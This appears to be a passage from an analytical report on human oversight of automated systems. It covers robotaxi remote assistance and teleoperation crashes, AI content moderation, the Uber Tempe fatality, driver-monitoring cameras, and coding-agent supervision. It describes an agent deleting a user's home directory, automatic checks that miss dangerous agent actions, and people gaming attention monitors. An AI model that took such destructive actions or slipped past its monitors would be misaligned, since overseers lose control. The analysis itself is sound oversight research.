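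On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars' requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

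Even short, infrequent requests can cause a backlog. If those 829 cars had each sent a one-minute request every ten minutes, they would have needed 83 workers. That is more than Waymo had on shift worldwide two months later, and the rest of the fleet needed help as well.

During the peak of the outage, Waymo's cars in the area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on unaided. But SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a later city hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline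 and its replies to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The outage also complicates the industry's assurance that its vehicles don't depend on remote staff. Waymo's software may resolve most requests by itself, but according to the company's filing, cars at dark signals wait for remote staff to avoid going through by mistake. Waiting is a reasonable default for a single car at a quiet junction, but dozens of cars waiting at once become a hazard.

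Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. This fits the evidence, since a company can foresee that a power cut will make many cars send the same query. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

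To reduce requests from its cars, Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives them more context. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. If the cars handle dark signals well, sending fewer requests removes delays that made nobody safer. But it also lowers coverage, because a car that misjudges a junction during a blackout is now less likely to request human confirmation first. The 7,000 crossings support Waymo's choice, though Waymo hasn't said how many of them involved a person's confirmation.

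Zoox describes a different response to overload in its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote workers are, and it can bring in more of them, shift work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Taking cars off the road before the queue grows means fewer rides, but it lets the remote workers keep doing their job as designed.

### Nineteen seconds a post

A moderation queue involves the same kind of staffing calculation, and a platform can manage with fewer people by giving each case less time. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes research led by Tania Chatterjee, who interviewed social media moderators in India and watched them work through screen sharing. The moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which allows 19 seconds per item with no breaks. At this pace, two people could review the 3,000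 posts in the earlier example. The platform would need six or seven if each post got a minute.

Chatterjee found that moderators often dealt with the quickest items first and left the complex ones waiting, which defeats the purpose of a queue meant for complex cases. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. Extra work made people less willing to object in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but here it pushed moderators towards the harsher decision.

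According to Chatterjee, these pressures cause errors that leave harmful posts up and take harmless ones down. Interviews and observation are good evidence of how these pressures change people's choices, but they can't show how many decisions were wrong.

Even with more time, people may disagree about what counts as a wrong decision. Barnoy compared how an AI system, paid moderators and 863 registered users judged the same ten uncivil comments from AOL's comment sections. The AI system could publish a comment and send it to a moderator afterwards, or hold it until a moderator approved it. A moderator made the final decision on every comment.

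The AI system and the moderators agreed on six of the ten comments. They disagreed on both hate speech comments but agreed on both violent ones. The AI system published seven comments, and moderators later blocked three of those. If the company had let every AI decision to publish stand, those three would have stayed up.

Most users would have kept those three comments up too. Across all ten comments, users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the moderators in 54%. So the moderators changed the outcomes, but whether they corrected errors depends on whose standard applies. The users didn't have to apply the company's rules, and they saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. The company also chose the comments, with advice from the researchers, as typical examples of each category, and ten comments are too few to estimate anyone's error rate.

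An organisation therefore has to decide what "harmful" means before it can calculate coverage or detection. Otherwise, a moderator who overrules the AI system may look like a good overseer under the company's rules but a censor under its users' standards.

### Language models take over the queue

Language models can now judge many of the posts that platforms used to send to people. In March 2026, Meta announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" on its platforms in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. It promised to switch only where the new models had consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests.

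Meta says the models should catch more serious violations, stop more scams and respond faster to events. They cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against losing an account.

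heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. The company expected them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

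The newspaper's sources said another motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. They also complained that the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, and that the models hid or blocked harmless posts. Meta denies all of this.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, gave a mostly favourable but conditional response. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less staff exposure to disturbing material. They warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They ask for independent oversight and want Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict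 zones.

If Meta's figures are accurate, replacing the reviewers means less human oversight and also less harm. That can be worthwhile, because a human reviewer who makes more mistakes than the model isn't protecting anyone. It may not be hard for a model to make fewer mistakes than a moderator who has 19 seconds per post.

However, a model can make 13% fewer errors overall and still make more in one language or during one war, which is why the board's request for detailed results matters. The appeals that people still decide concern accounts that Meta has disabled, so these reviewers can correct wrongful punishments but can't catch threats that the models missed. The models learned partly from people's decisions in earlier appeals. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human judgements to learn from when slang or politics change.

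### When an agent stops to ask

An AI agent may consult its user because the model decides it needs an answer, because a separate check has blocked an action, or because a fixed rule covers that type of action. These triggers miss different errors.

A model that decides when to ask a person will miss its own misunderstandings. The agent that deleted a user's home directory while trying to delete a file named "~" had no apparent reason to ask, because the command seemed to match the task. Agents can still choose their questions well. In the study of manipulative web pages by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator asked about every design that it didn't avoid itself, but the people who answered were less reliable.

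A separate check can catch actions that the agent didn't flag as uncertain, but people don't see the ones the check misses. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code missed some of the dangerous actions in both of its tests, and in auto mode, Claude Code takes such actions without asking the user.

When the agent does consult the user after a block, the check has already stopped the action, and the user can leave it blocked or let it through. The user's main contribution is therefore to correct false alarms. The check, not the user, prevents the harm, so an organisation is mistaken if it counts these consultations as human protection against dangerous actions. A user who approves too readily will also let through some actions that the check was right to block. The remote worker in Austin was in a similar position, because the car had already stopped.

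A fixed rule based on consequences can send cases to a person however confident the agent is. In the earlier bank example, a rule sent a specialist 50 actions a week that looked unusual, but these included only 5 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose 9 of the other 15 were transfers above €5,000 that looked normal. If the bank also sent the specialist every transfer above that amount, say another 60 a week, the share of harmful actions reaching the specialist would rise from 25% to 70%. The specialist would then have 110 cases a week to review instead of 50. Since the agent goes ahead with anything that waits longer than ten minutes, the bank would need to add staff or make the agent wait for an answer on the large transfers.

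## Teleoperation: when the person takes the controls

Teleoperators steer, brake and accelerate the car themselves, while remote assistants leave the driving to the software. Of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey, only Tesla reported letting staff drive cars remotely on public roads. Its crash reports are therefore a rare public record of what can go wrong during teleoperation.

### From the camera to the wheels

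Remote driving is a control loop that runs over a mobile network. Cameras on the car film the road, and software compresses the video and sends it to the operator's screen. The operator works out what is happening and steers or brakes. The command travels back over the network, the car carries it out, and the next frames show the result.

The operator sees where the car was a moment ago, and each command reaches a car that has since moved on. The distance it covers in between is

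**distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)**

A delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds up to half a second. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a car travels about 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph before the operator's command reaches it. If the operator takes a second to react, the distances grow to 6.7 and 20 metres.

Five companies gave Senator Markey's office figures for their delays in 2026. The last two columns of this table show how far a car would travel during the round trip, excluding reaction time. Motional gave separate figures for each direction. The other companies' round trips are calculated by assuming equal delays both ways.

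| Company | Delay each way | Round trip | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 0.9–1.3 m | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 1.7 m | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 1.8 m | 5.4 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
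| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 3.0 m | 8.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |

These distances are hypothetical, because remote staff at all five companies only give advice. Waymo's reply to Markey argues that advice is far less sensitive to delay than remote driving is, because the car keeps checking each suggestion against its surroundings. Neither Aurora nor Tesla, the company for which the delay matters most, gave a figure for it.

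Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office doesn't specify whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. If it is one-way, only Motional's video and the two worst cases reach 300 milliseconds. If it is round-trip, every figure in the table does except May Mobility's typical one.

A single limit on delay is a rough guide, because the danger depends on speed. In 300 milliseconds a car moves 27 centimetres at 2 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. Sudden changes in delay probably matter too. An operator can practise with a steady delay, but May Mobility's worst delay is roughly four times its typical one, and someone used to the shorter delay would start steering too late.

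### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla's operators drive a car only as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's reply, this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its driving software grants access. The system checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands.

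Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes the first two crashes, based on Tesla's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the third. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds two more from August. The total was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post on Tesla's crash data.

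| Crash | Before the crash | What the operator hit | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The car wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | One minor injury, no hospital stay |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped wing and tyre |
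| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Property damage |
| Dallas, August 2026 | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | Property damage |
| Austin, August 2026 | The operator was driving through an alley; the report gives no reason for the takeover | A dumpster | About 1 mph | Property damage |

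Delay alone is unlikely to explain all of these. Tesla described the Houston stump as "hidden", so a faster connection probably wouldn't have helped the operator see it. In Dallas, a car moving at 0.4 mph would have travelled about 9 centimetres in half a second. That could matter in such a narrow gap, but without Tesla's delay figures, outsiders can't tell whether it did. Electrek says remote driving is also difficult because operators have a limited view of the surroundings and no physical feel for the car. An operator who connects after a car gets stuck also has to work out the scene from scratch.

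Tesla's 10 mph cap would have allowed the speeds in all five crashes, though the three later crashes were much slower than the first two. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so a car hits a fence with sixteen times as much energy at 8 mph as at 2 mph. A strict speed limit therefore reduces the harm from an operator's mistake, even if it doesn't make mistakes less common.

The public learned about the first two only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash accounts. Markey had asked the companies in February about crashes in which remote staff played a part, but Tesla did not answer that question in its published reply, dated 26 March.

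The structured fields in the crash data are also misleading. Motorhead found that Tesla recorded a remote operator in the driver field in only three of the five reports, while all five list the automated system as "verified engaged". An analyst who counted crashes from those fields without reading the written accounts would attribute two human driving errors to the software.

### Why five crashes don't give a crash rate

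Lambert observes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is expected, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that meet certain criteria, and a takeover that freed a stuck car without hitting anything wouldn't appear in the data.

Calculating a crash rate requires the total number of takeovers, which Tesla doesn't disclose. One takeover in ten ended in a reported crash if there were 50, and one in a thousand if there were 5,000. The evidence is compatible with both figures, and with much higher or lower ones.

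Motorhead reports that Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, but remote operators presumably drove only a very small part of that. The fleet's mileage therefore can't replace the missing number, because dividing the operators' crashes by it would make remote driving look far safer than it may be.

Even a true rate would be hard to interpret. Operators take over in dead ends and narrow alleys where the software has got stuck, so they could easily crash more often than the software does on ordinary roads and still be the better drivers in those places. Their results need to be compared with those of other ways of dealing with the same stuck car, such as remote advice or sending someone to collect it. If the car is blocking an ambulance, moving it quickly may be worth a scraped bumper, but in a quiet dead end it might be better to wait an hour for an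 employee.

Motorhead also compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports those two companies have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. This is consistent with what the companies told Markey about their systems, but it doesn't show that remote advice is safer overall than remote driving. Bad advice can contribute to a crash in which the software is driving, and some bad advice, like the answer about the school bus in Austin, causes no crash.

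### Control or advice

Regardless of crash rates, Waymo's model has the advantage that the car's software checks a worker's suggestion before acting on it and can reject a mistaken one. Tesla's software determines whether an operator can take direct control and limits what the car can do under that control, but in these five cases it didn't prevent the operator from hitting something.

The second check has a drawback, because software that couldn't solve the problem may also reject the right solution. The car then stays where it is until someone reaches it. Waymo has built a tool for one dangerous case, when a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

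Direct remote control may become more useful as cars lose their steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a vehicle with no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin in September. If one blocked an ambulance, a police officer might not be able to get in and move it, the way an officer moved the Waymo car at the Austin shooting in March.

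Remote driving doesn't by itself disprove a company's claim to have a Level 4 system. The SAE standard requires such a system to reach a safe stop without human help, and in four of the five crashes the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. But the takeovers show that Tesla sometimes needs a human driver to finish the trip.

### Rules for remote drivers

According to Markey's office, no US federal standards govern remote assistance operations. California regulates some parts of the job. Zoox says it trains its remote staff according to a section of the state's autonomous vehicle rules, and Nuro says the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. These requirements help ensure that staff are competent, but even competent staff can't make up for a bad connection.

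Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance with a five-year trial period. Companies need permission to operate in a defined area, and the person at the remote controls counts as the driver.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended tighter rules for remote driving. A company would need special permission to let someone drive a vehicle they can't see directly unless a safety driver was on board, and nobody could drive a vehicle in Britain from abroad. The commission also wanted to protect remote drivers from prosecution for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection, which would help keep them from becoming Elish's "moral crumple zone".

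### Operator or overseer

Teleoperation can be seen as the strongest available form of oversight, because someone with direct control of a machine has more influence over it than a person in any of the other four roles. The software can't take a harmful action on its own, because it acts only on the operator's commands. The operator can also correct harm that the system has already caused, for example by driving away a robotaxi that is stuck across a junction.

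While a remote operator is driving, there is no automated driving to oversee. The system isn't choosing any actions, so there are no harmful ones to catch and the catch rate doesn't apply. Any new mistakes are the operator's own. Tesla partly reverses the supervision by using software that tries to detect inattentive operators.

This objection holds for the time the person spends driving, but not for the decisions that begin and end it. Someone who sees that a system is about to cause harm and takes control is exercising oversight. They exercise it again when they judge that the system can safely resume. In between, they are only driving. Oversight therefore depends on the power to decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

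Tesla's remote operators have little power to step in on their own initiative, because they connect only after the car or a rider asks for help, and the driving software must then let them drive. If the software failed to detect a flooded road and drove toward it at 30 mph, no operator would receive a request, and the car would be moving too fast for a takeover anyway. In the first two Austin crashes, the safety monitor in the car came closer to overseeing it, because the monitor noticed the problem and asked for help.

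Handing back control takes judgement too. An operator who has steered a car out of a dead end needs some reason to believe that the software can handle the next junction. Tesla says direct control is always temporary, but doesn't explain in its reply who decides that the software is ready to continue.

Taking over a browser agent's session is easier in one respect, because most web pages give the user time to think. Suppose the user sees the agent choosing a flight on the wrong date, takes over and books the right one. Noticing the mistake and stepping in was oversight, while booking the flight was ordinary use of a website. If the agent instead stops at a login page and asks the user to type a password, the agent decides when the user takes control. The user has complete control of the browser for half a minute but may learn nothing about the agent's earlier choices.

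A company that reports takeovers as evidence of oversight should therefore count the ones users started and the ones the agent requested separately. It also needs a reliable way to hand the session back to the agent. An agent that doesn't detect that the user has already paid might buy a second ticket.

A moderator who decides a post without an AI suggestion is also an operator. No suggestion can sway the moderator, but they also have no automated decision on that post to correct. The moderator becomes an overseer if they can act on what they learn about the system. For example, a moderator working during a riot might notice that the classifier is removing eyewitness videos, and switch off automatic removal for that topic until engineers fix the problem. Without that power, the moderator could decide every post in the queue correctly while the classifier kept removing videos that no moderator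 saw.

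## Passive monitoring: watching a system that does not wait

Tesla's remote operators step in when a car or a rider asks for help. A passive monitor gets no such request and has to notice the trouble alone, while the system carries on. This can work only if

**time from first visible sign to harm > time to notice + time to understand + time for the action to work**

The monitor can prevent the harm only if this time condition holds and they are watching, and even then they may fail.

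NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) summarises a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens of how quickly drivers respond to a hazard after looking away. Drivers glanced at something inside the car, and on some trials a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead once they looked up. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were steering by hand, and someone who has let a machine drive for half an hour will probably need longer.

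At 45 mph a car covers just over 20 metres a second. If a child steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will reach the child before the brakes come on. If a lorry has broken down 250 metres ahead on a straight road, the same driver has more than 12 seconds before reaching it. So the same monitor can meet the condition for some dangers but not others.

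AI agents can work too fast for a person to monitor. Suppose a coding agent runs one command a second and a programmer needs three seconds to read each one. After ten minutes the agent has run 600 commands and the programmer has read 200, which puts the programmer 6 minutes and 40 seconds behind. The programmer could keep up by skimming, but would recognise fewer harmful commands. Watching is more useful when harm builds up gradually. If an agent is sending wrong bills to 2,000 customers at one a second, a person who stops it after a minute prevents 97% of the wrong bills.

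### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and a camera that faced her.

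| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
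| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

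Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert left the operator a fifth of a second to react. Even an alert at the start of the pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for the drivers in the simulator study.

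An operator watching the road would have had more time. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was on a curve, but should have seen her once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and the agency estimated that braking within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening would have prevented the crash. Calculating from the distance gives slightly longer, 2.6 seconds, because a car at that speed needs about 22 metres to stop, which leaves 52 metres in which to react. The time condition therefore held narrowly for an attentive person, but the operator did not look up until the time to react had passed.

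The backup driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on another phone and that the show was playing on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

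### What the company had decided beforehand

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that this added to the operator's work and removed someone who might have spotted the danger or reminded the operator to look up.

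Uber's modified Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking. Uber switched that system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and a driver who did nothing. Across 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real odds were probably somewhat worse. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided a collision or slowed considerably.

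Uber also had good reason to doubt that its operators were watching. It banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. Supervisors seldom looked at the video from the cameras inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Nobody seems to have checked the video of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times and received a reward for her performance.

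The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Complacency fits the pattern of her glances less well than the agency suggests, because starting a television show before setting off is a decision not to do the job, rather than a tendency to check a reliable machine a little too rarely. The two may be connected, since few people would watch television in a car that often needed their help.

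### Moral crumple zones

*Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and said the police should investigate the operator further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

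*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to illustrate how the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when an automated system fails. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Early headlines still blamed human error.

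Elish also points to a gap in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the certificate still holds, and only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned. But people are bad at taking over suddenly after long inactivity, so the fault may lie in the handover.

Not every automated system produces this effect. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its maker. Elish suggests the difference arose because the technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

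One objection is that some operators are negligent. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, argues in an essay on self-driving cars that if an accident would not have happened without the driver's negligence, the driver deserves blame, even if designers share it. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear view. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when the streaming was still only suspected, and the later evidence makes it hard to describe Vasquez as having little control.

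Fatigue from watching can't explain why the operator looked away. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, but the streaming began before it reached them. University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* reports experts' view that a person in "monitoring mode" can concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most, which is roughly in line with the vigilance research. That limit suggests that even a conscientious replacement would have become unreliable before the end of a shift.

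Vasquez can therefore be both negligent and a crumple zone. Her conduct helped cause the death, and so did decisions Uber made months earlier. If Volvo's simulation is right, an equally inattentive person in an unmodified Volvo would probably not have killed anyone. The criminal case concerned only the operator, and convicting her did not make the job easier for the next monitor.

Uber made its own changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor.

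### Cameras, alerts and the drivers who learn them

Millions of ordinary drivers with Level 2 systems now do a version of Vasquez's job, and many cars monitor them with a camera or a steering wheel sensor. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can pass the camera's checks without watching the road. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

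In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The road was lit and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, several times longer than the drivers in the simulator study needed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver was using the car's central screen to look for directions to a charging station. BlueCruise warned him twice about looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash.

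In the last five seconds, the camera recorded the driver looking at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning, so the camera treated him as attentive. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It also cites laboratory work in which viewers given a very brief look at a road missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of scenes contained one. A 0.4-second check is therefore of little use to someone who expects an empty motorway.

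In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to the camera, she had been looking through the windscreen for at least five seconds, but a still image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a volunteer in the same position stare at a phone, the camera classified this as attention to the road. The stopped cars could have been in view for 5 seconds at her speed, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit, though a car in front may have hidden them for part of that time.

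Some drivers adapt to the checks in a similar way. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, a US safety organisation funded by insurers, describes 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month in a 2020 car. The car checked attention through small forces on the steering wheel, with no attention camera in use. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel. Around the time of each reminder, they looked away more, did more unrelated things and took both hands off the wheel more often, yet a company could present the fall in escalated reminders as proof that they were becoming more attentive.

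A companion study of 29 people driving Volvos found that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with partial automation than without it. In one of its three groups, drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. The people in that group drove a lot on motorways, and they were the only ones with updated attention reminders, so it is hard to tell from this figure whether the update helped.

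Both studies were small and used older cars, and neither compared drivers who got reminders with drivers who got none. Reminders may well prevent some very long lapses, and drivers in the Tesla study responded to them within about three seconds on average. But the studies do show that a response to a reminder is poor evidence of attention. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics uses the term "check behaviors" for glances or touches that meet the system's threshold without returning the driver's attention to the road.

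Cameras are still an improvement on steering-wheel sensors. CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Reveals Camera-Based Driver Monitoring Systems Perform Best but Not Foolproof* (2022) describes road tests in which cameras kept drivers more focused, though a determined driver could defeat them. The rule for interpreting the camera's images matters as much as the camera. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, looks for systems that detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and that reset only after the driver has looked at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit, but it is unclear whether a third warning would have worked better than the first two.

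Giving drivers something to do may help more than reminding them to watch. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers were more willing to steer or hold the wheel in awkward situations if their car let them share the steering. Drivers whose systems switch off at their touch seem to learn to keep their hands away. The survey recorded only what drivers said they would do, so the finding needs to be confirmed on the road.

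In-car safety monitors in robotaxis have much the same job as Vasquez, sometimes with fewer controls. A monitor in the passenger seat who has only a stop button can't swerve, and stopping abruptly on a fast road is itself dangerous. The monitor also has to judge, often within a second or two, whether the car is about to make a mistake or only brake a little late. A safety monitor was on board during the first of Tesla's remote-driving crashes, so having an employee in the car doesn't guarantee safety either.

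### Watching an agent work

A programmer who switches off a coding agent's approval prompts becomes a passive monitor. The agent runs its commands, and the programmer can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, as of February, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, although the tool still asked for approval by default. Among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

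Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently, saving their attention for when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, observing that these users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The figures could reflect either closer or looser supervision, because an experienced user may set larger tasks, so that each turn contains more actions. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 20 (both numbers are invented), the interruption rate falls slightly, from 5 to 4.5 per 1,000 actions. A user who gets no approval prompts also can't reject an action at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections.

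People also interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a change of mind or a long wait. If 1% of turns contain a harmful action, a user who interrupts 9% of turns could be stopping all of those actions or none of them.

The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations that have nothing to do with supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that some of it may reflect users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been bolder from the start than those who gave up after ten. Because Anthropic owns the product, it can follow whole sessions and see well when people step in. But it would need to compare the same users over time to separate learning from selection.

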